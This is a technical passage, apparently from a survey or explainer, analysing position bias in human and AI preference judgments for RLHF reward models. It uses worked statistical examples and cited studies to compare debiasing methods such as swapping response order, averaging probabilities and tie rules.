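Choosing pairs at random mixes strong and weak items, but it doesn't randomize which side each one appears on. A program could draw its pairs at random and still always print the lower-numbered item on the left. The age data are the best available evidence that scattered individual biases do little damage to a ranking, but even there, the balance of the sides is an assumption. Balanced sides would explain why so few photographs moved.

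### Opposite biases hide each other

The biases of the flagged annotators in the table partly cancel when pooled. Suppose they cancel completely, with half the annotators having a bias of $b = 2$ toward the first response and the other half $b = -2$. A coin flip decides the order of the responses in every judgment. On equally good responses, the first group picks the first one 88% of the time and the second group 12%, so the pooled split is exactly 50 to 50. A developer who checks only the pooled split will conclude that there is no position bias.

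The effective sample size at a tie is still 18% of the actual size, the same as if every annotator favored the same position, because it depends on the strength of a bias and not on its direction. The loss can't be detected from the pooled numbers.

Recording only the order of the responses doesn't help, because fitting a single $b$ to these annotators gives zero and leaves the usable share at 18%. Recording only who gave each answer doesn't help either, because each person's choices, averaged over both orders, look like those of an indecisive judge with no position bias. With both records, the developer can fit a separate $b$ for each annotator, and the usable share rises to 42%.

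Once the records exist, a strong bias can be detected from a small number of judgments. In 20 near ties, an annotator with $b = 2$ will pick the first response about 18 times, and an unbiased annotator would do so at least that often only about once in 5,000 tries. Weak biases take more judgments to detect, because the standard error of one person's $b$ after $n$ near ties is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$. With a limit of 40 judgments per person, as in the reading data, the standard error is at least 0.32. Detecting the 60% judge's bias of 0.41 would take around 100 near ties. For annotators with fewer judgments than that, the developer can pull the individual estimates toward the group average to avoid inferring a bias from a few judgments.

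### Whose preferences count

Collecting more comparisons can make up for lost precision, but it can't restore the weight that an annotator's preferences lose to position bias. The earlier example of 55 annotators who like detail and 45 who like brevity showed this for lapses, and a shift bias can also reverse the learned preference.

Suppose annotators compare two kinds of answer to a programming question, one with a worked example and one without. Half the annotators have no position bias and prefer the answer without the example by a gap of 0.5. The other half have a position bias of size 2 and prefer the answer with the example by 0.7. A coin flip sets the order each time, and it doesn't matter which side the biased annotators favor.

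If nobody were biased, the first half of annotators would choose the answer with a worked example 37.8% of the time and the second half 66.8%, or 52.3% overall. The reward model would score that answer slightly higher because its supporters feel more strongly. With the bias, the second half choose it only 57.6% of the time, so the overall share drops to 47.7% and the reward model scores answers without examples higher.

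Each biased annotator still leans toward the response they prefer on average, so the proof that randomization preserves a judge's preference holds for every person in the example. It fails for the group because the bias shrinks the second half's majority but not the first half's. The second half's lead over an even split falls from 16.8 points to 7.6, so each of its annotators counts for about 45% of an unbiased annotator with the same taste. Its annotators would have to outnumber the first half's by 1.6 to 1 to break even.

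The reversal depends on two conditions. First, the groups' preferences must be nearly balanced. If the second half preferred worked examples by 2 instead of 0.7, the examples would still win 56% of the votes. Second, position bias must be correlated with preference. If position-prone annotators have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, their votes pull every result toward an even split without favoring either side.

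Neither Xu and colleagues nor Bugakova and colleagues report whether biased annotators have different tastes. Most of their tasks have a right answer, so weighting annotators unequally affects only accuracy. The exception is the university data, in which people from the United States, Canada, Spain, France, Japan and elsewhere said where they would rather study, and the flagged annotators gave 23% of the answers. In reward modeling, a link between position bias and taste seems plausible, because an annotator in a hurry is more likely to click by position and may also prefer short answers, but this is an untested guess.

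### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator was judging by, or lapses of reason. By this definition, an unrecorded response order is one hidden variable and an annotator's sensitivity to it is another.

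They prove that a reward model fitted to such data, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives, over all the hidden contexts. The worked example has only one alternative, so the Borda count is the share of votes, which position bias lowered from 52.3% to 47.7%.

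The rule can give a poor result even without position bias. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor leaving it out, even though the majority gain slightly and the minority lose a great deal, because each comparison records only which answer a person preferred, not how strongly. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. So even if correcting for position bias gives every annotator's vote its full weight, the result may not be the best one for the annotators.

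One of their theorems shows that the learned order matches the order of the average values if the disturbance that hidden context adds to each response's value is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Randomizing the order comes close to meeting this condition for a single judge, since each response is equally likely to get the bonus for the favored slot. The bonuses aren't independent, because only one response can be in the favored slot, but the direct proof for a single judge covers that case. The condition fails with several judges of different tastes, because the disturbance then includes the annotator's taste, which affects responses differently.

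Their setup also assumes that the order of responses doesn't matter. Randomizing the order with a fair coin makes this true of the averaged votes, so the reward model can fit them with no sign of a problem.

### Dropping, modeling and reweighting annotators

The obvious remedies depend on identifying the biased annotators, which requires a record of the response order and of who gave each answer. They have very different effects on the balance between groups. The table applies each remedy to the worked example with unlimited data.

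| What the developer does | Learned gap in favor of worked examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond randomizing the order | −0.09 |
| Drops the biased annotators | −0.50 |
| Fits each annotator's bias, with one reward for everyone | −0.13 |
| Does the same, and counts each biased vote 2.4 times | +0.11 |
| Fits a separate reward for each group and averages the two | +0.10 |
| For comparison, the gap if nobody were biased | +0.09 |

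Dropping annotators is the worst choice here because it removes the preferences of the half of the population that likes worked examples. It works well for people who click the same side every time, because their answers don't reflect a preference between the responses. But in the age data, such people gave only 133 of the 1,645 flagged judgments. Someone who clicked left 213 times and right 66 times was probably reading at least some of the pairs.

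More surprisingly, modeling the bias doesn't restore the balance. Fitting one shared reward removes the shrinkage that position bias causes, but the fitted reward still scores answers without examples higher, by a slightly larger margin than before. A vote on a near tie from an annotator with $b = 2$ contains 42% as much information about the gap as an unbiased vote, so the fit gives it about 42% of the weight. This weighting is right when all the annotators are trying to measure the same quantity, such as the age of a person in a photograph, because less precise measurements should count for less. When annotators have different preferences, it shifts the model toward the preferences of the less biased ones.

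A developer can compensate by weighting each biased vote by the inverse of its usable share. Here the weight is about 2.4, which brings the learned gap back to +0.11. This makes the estimate less precise, because the weighting also amplifies errors in those votes. Alternatively, the developer can estimate each group's preferences separately and combine them with deliberately chosen weights, but this requires enough judgments from each group, or from each annotator, to fit those preferences.

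CrowdBT handles this kind of disagreement badly because it assumes one true ranking and treats anyone who departs from it as unreliable or malicious. If the two kinds of answer made up the whole dataset, it could fit the votes perfectly by giving the biased group a quality of 0.19 and reversing most of their answers. The fit would reach that solution if it started by assuming that all annotators are perfect, as Chen and colleagues recommend when most of them are good. Real annotators agree on many pairs, which would keep the group's estimated quality well above 0.19, but their votes would still count for less than they should.

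Chen and colleagues offer a safeguard for factual tasks that takes only a few extra comparisons per annotator. In a simulation in which annotators were right only a third of the time, CrowdBT's accuracy was 0.11 when it initially assumed every annotator was reliable, and 0.90 when it based its initial reliability estimates on each annotator's answers to five pairs with known answers. A developer could show a few such pairs in both orders to catch people who click by position. Questions of taste have no known answers, but pairing an obviously broken response with a good one would serve the same purpose.

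Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy doesn't need annotator identities. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, and a wide range indicates that something unrecorded affects the choices. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The response's text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the unrecorded difference. It would probably detect a large position bias too, since that also makes choices less predictable from the text. But it couldn't distinguish inattentive annotators from attentive ones who disagree, and a developer would need to handle those two cases differently.

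The most effective remedies depend on records that developers often lack. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note that the datasets available for analysis usually contain the prompts, the responses and the label, and often the time of the judgment, but do not reliably include annotator identities. The paper proposes a hypothesis about annotators whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions, and reports no new measurements.

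A model with one bias term per annotator can't capture changes in a person's bias while they work. If someone reads carefully in the first hour but carelessly clicks left in the third, a single fitted bias would overcorrect the careful answers and undercorrect the careless ones. If the dataset includes the time and response order of each judgment, along with an anonymous annotator number, the developer can fit a separate bias for each stretch of work, or at least check whether annotators choose the first response more often as a session goes on.

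## AI labelers asked in both orders

A language model that judges pairs of responses has no memory of earlier calls, so a developer can show it the same pair in both orders without the first verdict influencing the second. A human annotator may remember the pair, and a repeated judgment costs about as much as a new one, which helps explain why PARIKSHA repeated only a tenth of its pairs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) estimates that labeling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation, so a developer can afford to run the swap test on a whole dataset and count the verdicts that position decided. The tilt in NVIDIA's human data is only indirect evidence of that number.

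### Position-decided verdicts in RLAIF

Lee and colleagues at Google studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model provides the preference labels that people provide in RLHF. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as labelers. In the swap test, each labeler compared pairs of Reddit post summaries in both orders.

| Labeler | Chose the same position in both orders | Position it favored in those cases |
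|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

Models from one family had opposite position biases, so a developer can't assume that a smaller version has the same bias as a larger one. The rates are probably lower than they would be for near ties, because the evaluation summaries came from pairs on which human annotators had expressed high confidence, and most of those should have been easy to judge.

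To counter position bias, Lee and colleagues averaged the labeler's judgments from the two orders. They used the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2" rather than its written verdict. If the labeler gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second, the label is 0.6 in favor of A, and training pushes the reward model to predict a 60% win rate for A.

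Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time. The figure was 73% for a model trained on human labels, a difference that isn't statistically significant, and 68% for one trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels. So a labeler that had followed position on more than half of a set of mostly easy pairs produced useful labels when its judgments were averaged over both orders. Because the experiment didn't test labels from a single order, it doesn't show how much of the result came from the averaging.

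### How the bias depends on the quality gap

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 AI judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. In each comparison, the judge chose between a candidate model's answer and the answer of a fixed baseline, and then did so again with the order reversed. Shi and colleagues report three measures:

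- **Repetition stability** is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times in the same order.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same after the swap.
- **Preference fairness** runs from −1, if the judge always picks the first answer, to 1, if it always picks the second. Zero means no net lean.

The most capable judges had a repetition stability of about 0.95 or higher, even with random sampling turned on, so asking one of them again in the same order would mostly repeat any mistake it had made.

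Position consistency on MT-Bench was 0.82 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, and 0.57 for both Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Position bias also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a preference fairness of 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 had 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench. A position term $b$ fitted to a judge's chat comparisons could therefore be wrong for the same judge's coding comparisons. Part of the change might come from the answer format, though, since only DevBench allowed ties.

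Shi and colleagues' main finding is that a judge's consistency depends on how much the answers differ in quality. They measure this difference by how far the candidate's win rate against the baseline is from 50%. A win means that the judge picked the candidate in both orders, while ties and changed verdicts count as half a win. Consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose as the win rate moved away in either direction. Each judge showed the same pattern separately, although with many exceptions. The length of the answers had very little effect on consistency.

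Part of this link is built into the measure, because the quality gap and the consistency are calculated from the same verdicts. Each changed verdict counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. If a judge changes its verdict on half of a candidate's questions, the win rate can't go above 75% or below 25%, so a high win rate guarantees high consistency. But a win rate near 50% doesn't guarantee low consistency. A candidate that won half of its questions in both orders and lost the other half in both orders would have a win rate of 50% and perfect consistency. The dip in consistency near 50% is therefore real evidence of a link, though measuring the quality gap with human votes would be a cleaner test.

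Like the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the result favors the shift model over the lapse model for AI judges. A judge that lapsed at a constant rate would follow position equally often on easy and hard pairs. Shi and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the judges agreed on over half of the MT-Bench comparisons, and that position bias was most common on comparisons where the judges disagreed.

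### Newer judges

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran a swap test on 12 judges with 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges could call a tie, and they gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table shows the average for all 12 judges and individual results for six.

| Judge | First position won in both orders | Second position won in both orders | Verdict unchanged |
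|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The three figures in a row don't add up to 100% because in the remaining cases, 16% on average, the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. These cases matter most for Qwen3-32B. It has almost no overall preference for either position, so measuring how often it picks the first response would reveal no problem, but its verdict changed with the order about a third of the time.

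GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are much more consistent than the small models, but their figures are somewhat inflated because a judge that calls a tie in both orders counts as consistent, and human annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. On average, position bias was more than three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness, and at least twice as strong in English as in Hindi or French.

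All three models date from 2025. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. When the two answers were identical, these two judges called a tie every time, in 1,200 comparisons for Claude and 400 for DeepSeek. This test is easy because a judge can see that the texts match word for word, whereas a typical near tie has different texts of similar quality. Order did affect these judges when only one answer displayed citations. Their bias apparently depends on the text, so a constant $b$ can't represent it.

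### From two verdicts to one label

A developer who can ask in both orders has to decide what to do with the two answers. Suppose a labeler follows the shift model with $b = 2$, and A is better than B by 0.5, a near tie. The labeler gives A a 92.4% chance of being better when A comes first and an 18.2% chance when A comes second.

**One random order** takes one call to the labeler. If the developer takes the labeler's more likely answer, A wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second, so the label depends only on the coin flip. The proof that randomization preserves the better response's lead assumed that a judge picks the first response more often the better it is. But a labeler that always gives its most likely answer picks the first response every time unless the second is better by more than 2, so smaller gaps don't affect its votes. In practice, the labeler's impression of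 quality varies between pairs of the same kind, so the share of pairs in which it picks the first response changes smoothly with the quality gap instead of jumping at the threshold.

Lee and colleagues' method asks the labeler in both orders, which takes two calls, and averages the two probabilities. The average of 92.4% and 18.2% is 55.3%, which favors the better response, but the reward model learns a gap of 0.21 instead of 0.5. The method removes the lean toward one position but still shrinks the gap, because averaging probabilities over both orders gives the same result as averaging many votes in random order. Averaging the log-odds would remove both effects, as in the worked example.

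Averaging log-odds works only as well as the labeler's probabilities, which can be very extreme. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*) found that when GPT-4o explained its reasoning before choosing a winner, the spread of its probabilities fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o was almost certain of every verdict, so its probabilities no longer showed which calls were close.

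**Marking disagreements as ties** also takes two calls. The two verdicts on this pair conflict, so the label is 50% and training pushes the scores of A and B together. The tie discards the fact that the labeler was more confident in A when A came first than in B when B came first. **Dropping disagreements** leaves the pair out of the training data, so training doesn't push the scores together, but the reward model trains on fewer closely matched pairs.

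Wang and colleagues measured how much information ties discard. Their judges compared each RewardBench pair in both orders and could choose either response or call the two equal. A tie earned half credit for accuracy. Squared error measures how far each label is from the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Judge | Label | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining first | Opposite verdicts become a tie | 56.7% | 0.240 |
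| | Winner by averaged probabilities | 73.1% | 0.265 |
| | Graded score from averaged probabilities | 73.2% | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, no explanation | Opposite verdicts become a tie | 89.3% | 0.090 |
| | Winner by averaged probabilities | 90.3% | 0.094 |
| | Graded score from averaged probabilities | 90.4% | 0.078 |

The rules differ only on pairs where the order changed the verdict. Averaging can gain at most half credit on a tied pair, so a 16-point difference means that Llama-3.1-8B's verdict changed with the order on at least about a third of the pairs. GPT-4o's verdict changed less often, so the choice of rule has little effect on its accuracy. A tie is a better label than a forced winner by squared error, and a graded label is better than either. Wang and colleagues didn't train reward models on these labels, so we can only infer the effect on training from the quality of the labels.

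Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller judge, was more accurate when it scored each response separately (79.3%) than when it used the best pairwise method (76.8%). GPT-4o was more accurate with pairs, at 90.5% against 88.0%.

### Whether the second call is worth it

A developer could use the second call to label a new pair instead. The table compares the two options by what a reward model learns with unlimited data and by how useful each call is on a near tie, relative to a call to an unbiased labeler. It assumes that the labeler always gives its most likely answer, and that its impression of the gap between responses varies across pairs of the same kind as in the Bradley-Terry model but is the same in both orders of one pair.

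| Method | Gap of 0.5 learned as, b = 2 | Gap of 3 learned as, b = 2 | Value per call, b = 1 | Value per call, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order, not recorded | 0.21 | 1.83 | 62% | 18% |
| Both orders, disagreements tied | 0.21 | 1.83 | 57% | 37% |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 0.88 | 4.69 | 57% | 37% |
| One random order, recorded, with b fitted | 0.50 | 3.00 | 79% | 42% |

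With the same number of calls, a developer can ask about each pair in both orders or ask about twice as many pairs in one random order each. Using both orders is more informative only if the bias is strong enough that the labeler picks the first of two equal responses more than 75% of the time ($b \gtrsim 1.1$).

Counting disagreements as ties pulls scores together, so the reward model understates every gap. Dropping them makes it overstate every gap, because the only close pairs left in the data are those on which the labeler happened to have a strong preference. Dropping multiplies the small gap by 1.75 and the large one by 1.56, while tying multiplies them by 0.43 and 0.61. Because the overstatement is more even, a developer can correct most of it with the drift penalty.

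But dropping verdicts that change with the order also changes the mix of the data. Claude 3 Haiku gave the same verdict in both orders on 57% of Shi and colleagues' MT-Bench pairs and 23% of their DevBench pairs. A developer who dropped the rest would lose 43% of the chat data and 77% of the software data, and the reward model would learn mostly from chat.

Recording the order and fitting $b$ gives the best figures in the table, but it assumes a constant bias. Results from Shi and colleagues and from Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that the bias changes with the task, the language and the criterion. Asking in both orders does not require estimating the bias. A developer could therefore run the swap test on a sample from each kind of task, and ask twice only where the labeler's choice often changes when the order is swapped.

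### Ties and modest differences

Some developers may prefer ties because a tie can't favor the wrong response. Zhao and colleagues studied whether preferring ties discards real information. Their ties came from instructions rather than swapped orders, so the study tests the tie rule only by analogy. However, it used recent judges and checked the answers with human annotators.

They wanted to remove a bias toward answers that display citations. They built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs, so the difference was modest but real. The judges saw the pairs in both orders, under five increasingly strict prompts. The table shows how often the judges picked the complete answer. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties.

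| Judge | Plain prompt | Warned about citations | Told to ignore citation formatting | Correctness first, support as tiebreaker | Tie if both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The last column is a stress test, because its prompt practically instructs the judge to call these pairs ties. The earlier columns are more informative. Claude and DeepSeek lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of the real differences under an instruction a careful developer might well write, while GPT-5.5 lost almost none. In the tests that Zhao and colleagues report, the three commercial judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so the ties mainly erased modest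 differences.

Some of the ties were correct. Zhao and colleagues built another 100 pairs so close that annotators mostly called them ties. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the slightly worse answer with citations in 50.5% of these comparisons. The mildest warning reduced this to zero for all three commercial judges, while losing at most three points on the pairs with a real difference. On these pairs, the stricter prompts could not reduce the bias further and only lost information.

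With the fourth prompt, Claude called a tie on 42% of the pairs with a real difference, and the annotators had also called a tie on only about one in eight of those. In the table, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of single comparisons. If the 42% counts every pair with a tie in at least one order, then on about 27 of the 100 pairs Claude called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Order can thus determine whether a judge sees a difference, as it did in a sixth of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*.

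The tie rule for swapped orders is less drastic than a strict prompt because it affects only pairs on which the verdict followed position. It ties more pairs as the bias grows. With a true gap of 1 and the same assumptions as before, it ties 16% of pairs for a labeler that picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time, 38% at $b = 1$ and 68% at $b = 2$. If the same kind of difference appears in many pairs, the remaining verdicts still favor the better response, and the reward model learns the difference at a reduced scale. A difference that appears in only one pair is lost if that pair becomes a tie. Averaging the labeler's probabilities over both orders preserves some of that difference, so it is the better default when the labeler reports usable probabilities.

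### What carries over to human annotators

The arithmetic is the same for any judge, whether a developer calls a tie, averages the verdicts or drops the pair. People probably also rely on position most when responses are close, as the slight preferences in NVIDIA's data suggest. But a developer can't read probabilities from a person, so averaging two conflicting human verdicts gives exactly a tie.

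An AI labeler's position bias is easier to find and fix than human annotators' bias, because one model makes all the judgments. A developer can measure it for the whole dataset with a few thousand calls that present response pairs in both orders, but has to repeat the measurement for each task and after each change of model. Human annotators can have opposite biases that cancel out in the overall split, so the developer has to test each person in both orders.

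With a single AI labeler, position bias also can't shift weight between annotators with different tastes. The problem returns if a developer pools labels from several models. In a panel of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B with random orders, position would decide more of Qwen's votes, those votes would cancel out, and the pooled labels would lean toward GPT-5's preferences. The models in a panel may also make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. The majority vote of the five was slightly worse than the best single judge.

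People may still be less biased by position than AI judges on the pairs where it matters most. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judge pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference using NVIDIA's annotation guidelines. They report severe position bias in both models, whereas the human annotators had favored one position by only about five points. In *PRIMEAPE*, however, human annotators preferred the response labeled A in 58% to 64% of judgments, leaving out ties, on every criterion except safety. Because only one annotator labeled each pair, we can't tell from the data whether this was position bias or whether better responses appeared more often as A.

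## Long answers against short ones: when the bias depends on length

The proof that randomizing the order with a fair coin preserves the better response's lead assumed that a judge's choice depends only on position and quality. But position bias can also depend on the texts, most obviously on their length, because a reader is more likely to abandon a response that takes three minutes to read than one that takes thirty seconds. Randomizing the order then cancels only part of the bias. The rest becomes a preference about length, which a scalar reward model can learn because length is visible in the text.

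### Two equally good answers

Suppose a judge compares a long answer with an equally good short one. When the long answer comes first, the judge reads both in full, and the first position gains 0.4 in log-odds. When the short answer comes first, the judge skims the long one and misses some of its merits, and the first position gains 1.0.

The long answer wins 59.9% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. When a fair coin decides the order, it wins 43.4% overall, and the reward model scores it about 0.27 below the short answer. The model has learned a penalty on long answers even though the judge has no preference about length. More data only makes the penalty more certain. After about 230 votes, 43.4% is already two standard errors below an even split.

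Under this judge, a long answer must be better than the short one by 0.3 to win half the time. An unbiased judge would pick that long answer 57% of the time, so the reward model ranks some long answers below short ones even though most careful readers would prefer the long ones.

The effect can also go the other way. A long first answer may make a short second one look thin. If being first adds 1.0 to the long answer's score but only 0.4 to the short one's, the long answer wins 56.6% of the votes and the model learns a bonus of 0.27 for length. The same happens if readers favor the second position, and favor it more when it holds the long answer, perhaps because they have just seen so much detail.

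Lapses have a similar effect. Suppose people give up and click the first response in 10% of comparisons when the second is short and in 30% when it is long. If the two answers are equally good, the long one then wins 55% of the time in the first slot and 35% in the second, or 45% overall. To win half the time, it must be better by 0.25 in log-odds.

### The part that a coin can't cancel

Let $g(x,y)$ be the log-odds that a judge picks $x$ when $x$ comes first and $y$ second. A pair has two such numbers, one for each order. Define their half-difference and their half-sum:

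$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[g(x,y) - g(y,x)], \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[g(x,y) + g(y,x)]$$

Exchanging the names $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of $d$ and leaves $s$ alone. So $d$ is a preference for one text over the other, and $s$ is a preference for the first position that applies whichever text is there. When $x$ comes first, it wins with log-odds $d + s$. When it comes second, it wins with log-odds $d - s$. With a fair coin, its overall win rate is

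$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\sigma(d+s) + \sigma(d-s)]$$

This is the formula for a judge with a constant bias, with $d$ in place of the true gap and $s$ in place of $b$, so $x$ wins more than half the votes exactly when $d$ is positive. The half-sum shrinks the learned gap but never reverses its sign.

In the example, $d$ is $(0.4 - 1.0)/2 = -0.3$ for the long answer and $s$ is 0.7. According to the formula, a bias of 0.7 shrinks a gap of 0.3 to 0.27.

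For a biased judge, $g(x,y)$ is the true gap plus the bonus the first position gets in that order. The half-difference is the true gap plus half the difference between the two bonuses. Randomization therefore keeps the direction of preference right if the bonus is the same in both orders, even when it varies from pair to pair. A position bias that grows with the combined length of the two answers is harmless in this sense, because swapping them doesn't change that length. The harm comes from a bonus that depends on which answer comes first.

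A scalar reward model can fit this error exactly, unlike the gaps distorted by a constant bias, which don't add up across pairs. Suppose the first position gains 0.2 plus another 0.2 for every 100 words in the second answer. That reproduces the example if the answers have 100 and 400 words. The half-difference then contains a deduction of 0.1 per 100 words, which a scalar model can apply to each response's score separately. The deduction applies at all lengths, so a 1,000-word answer loses 0.9 against a 100-word one. Checking the model on fresh votes from the same judges won't reveal the problem, because the deduction helps it predict those votes.

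Recording the order doesn't help here. A developer who fits a constant bias to the example gets $b = 0.7$ and a gap of −0.30. This removes the shrinkage and restores the false length penalty to its full size.

### What a swap test can't separate

A judge with a constant bias of 0.7 who really does value the long answer 0.3 less could also have produced the votes in the example. The log-odds for the first position would be the same, 0.4 when the long answer comes first and 1.0 when the short one does. Showing this pair in both orders, however many times, can't distinguish a reader who skims from one who dislikes long answers. A developer should remove the length penalty if it comes from skimming, but not if it reflects what the annotators want.

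Adding pairs of equal length helps a little. Consider four kinds of reader who all produce the same votes on the mixed pair:

- One skims any long second answer. The first position gains 0.4 when the second answer is short and 1.0 when it is long, and the reader has no opinion about length.
- One tires with the total amount of text and also dislikes length. The first position gains 0.4 for two short answers, 0.7 for one of each and 1.0 for two long ones, and a long answer is worth 0.3 less to this reader.
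- One skims only by comparison. The first position gains 0.7 when the answers are equally long, 1.0 when the second is longer and 0.4 when it is shorter. This reader has no opinion about length.
- One has a constant bias of 0.7 and dislikes length by 0.3.

The table gives the log-odds that each reader picks the first answer when the answers are equally good apart from their length.

| First answer, second answer | Skims any long second answer | Tires, and dislikes length | Skims by comparison | Constant bias, and dislikes length |
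|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, short | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Short, long | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short, short | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Long, long | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Pairs of equal length split the four readers into two groups. Each group contains one reader who is indifferent to length and one who dislikes it, and further swapping the order of the responses doesn't distinguish those two.

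A developer who is willing to assume how the bias works can still use the equal-length pairs. If only the length of the second answer matters, the false penalty is half the difference between the first-position bonus on long pairs and on short pairs. Here that is $(1.0 - 0.4)/2 = 0.3$, which the developer can subtract. About 200 near ties of each kind would be enough to detect the difference between the two bonuses, since the first answer would win 73% of the long pairs and 60% of the short ones. The correction is wrong if the readers tire and also dislike length, because it then erases a real preference.

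### Tests that could separate them

Outside information, such as reading time, can show whether annotators skim a long answer when it comes second or simply dislike long answers, which the votes alone can't show. A reader who skims spends less time on a long answer when it comes second than when it comes first, while one who only dislikes long answers reads them the same way in both positions. The time has to be recorded for each answer separately. Mikhailov and colleagues report that annotators took 12 minutes per comparison on average, but this includes fact-checking and writing five explanations, so it can't show whether anyone finished the second answer. An interface that reveals one answer at a time would make it possible to time each one.

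Another test varies the length while keeping the content fixed. A developer could have the same points written in 100 words and in 400, and ask for comparisons in both orders. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used this approach for formatting. They removed a feature, such as bold text or a list, from responses that contained it, which gave them 200 otherwise identical pairs per feature. Length is harder to isolate than bold type, because extra words either add information or waste the reader's time, and a dislike of padding is a legitimate preference.

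A sharper test is to put a mistake near the end of a long answer. A careful reader marks the answer down equally in either position, but a reader who skims the second answer often misses the mistake there, and so marks it down less on average. Neither a constant position bias nor a dislike of length predicts that difference, at least if their effects add up on the log-odds scale.

Developers can also measure quality without comparisons, by having separate annotators rate each answer alone or by using questions with checkable solutions. If long and short answers score equally but the short ones win the comparisons, the comparison format is the likely cause. Length may also affect ratings of single answers, though, since people can tire of reading one long text.

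The test is easiest if the bias comes from lapses. When the first answer is obviously broken and the second is good, nearly every vote for the first is a lapse. In the earlier example, the broken answer would win 10% of the time against a short good answer and 30% against a long one. A dislike of long answers is unlikely to make anyone choose a broken one, so a few hundred such pairs would show whether lapses depend on length.

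### Length and position in AI judges

The position bias of AI judges could also depend on length, though not because of boredom. The published tests mostly concern the half-sum, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether position bias creates a length preference.

Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression to look for effects of length. They tried to predict how often a judge's verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, and which position the judge favors. The predictors were the average lengths of the questions, answers and full prompts, along with the judge, the task, the model that wrote the answer and the quality gap. The procedure adds or removes one variable at a time and keeps the set that best balances fit and simplicity.

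Shi and colleagues conclude that position bias is only weakly related to answer length. Across their two benchmarks, length dropped out of the statistical model for consistency. It stayed in the model for the favored position, but removing it increased the unexplained variation by only 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for the quality gap and 32% for the identity of the judge.

This is some evidence against the two readers in the table whose position effect grows when both answers get longer. Shi and colleagues compared every candidate with the same baseline answers, so a longer average mostly means a longer candidate answer, and a bias that grew with length should have shifted the favored position. The result doesn't count against a judge that skims by comparison, because that judge's half-sum is the same at every length. Neither measure shows whether the longer answer won, and Shi and colleagues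 leave interactions between factors such as length and quality gap to future work.

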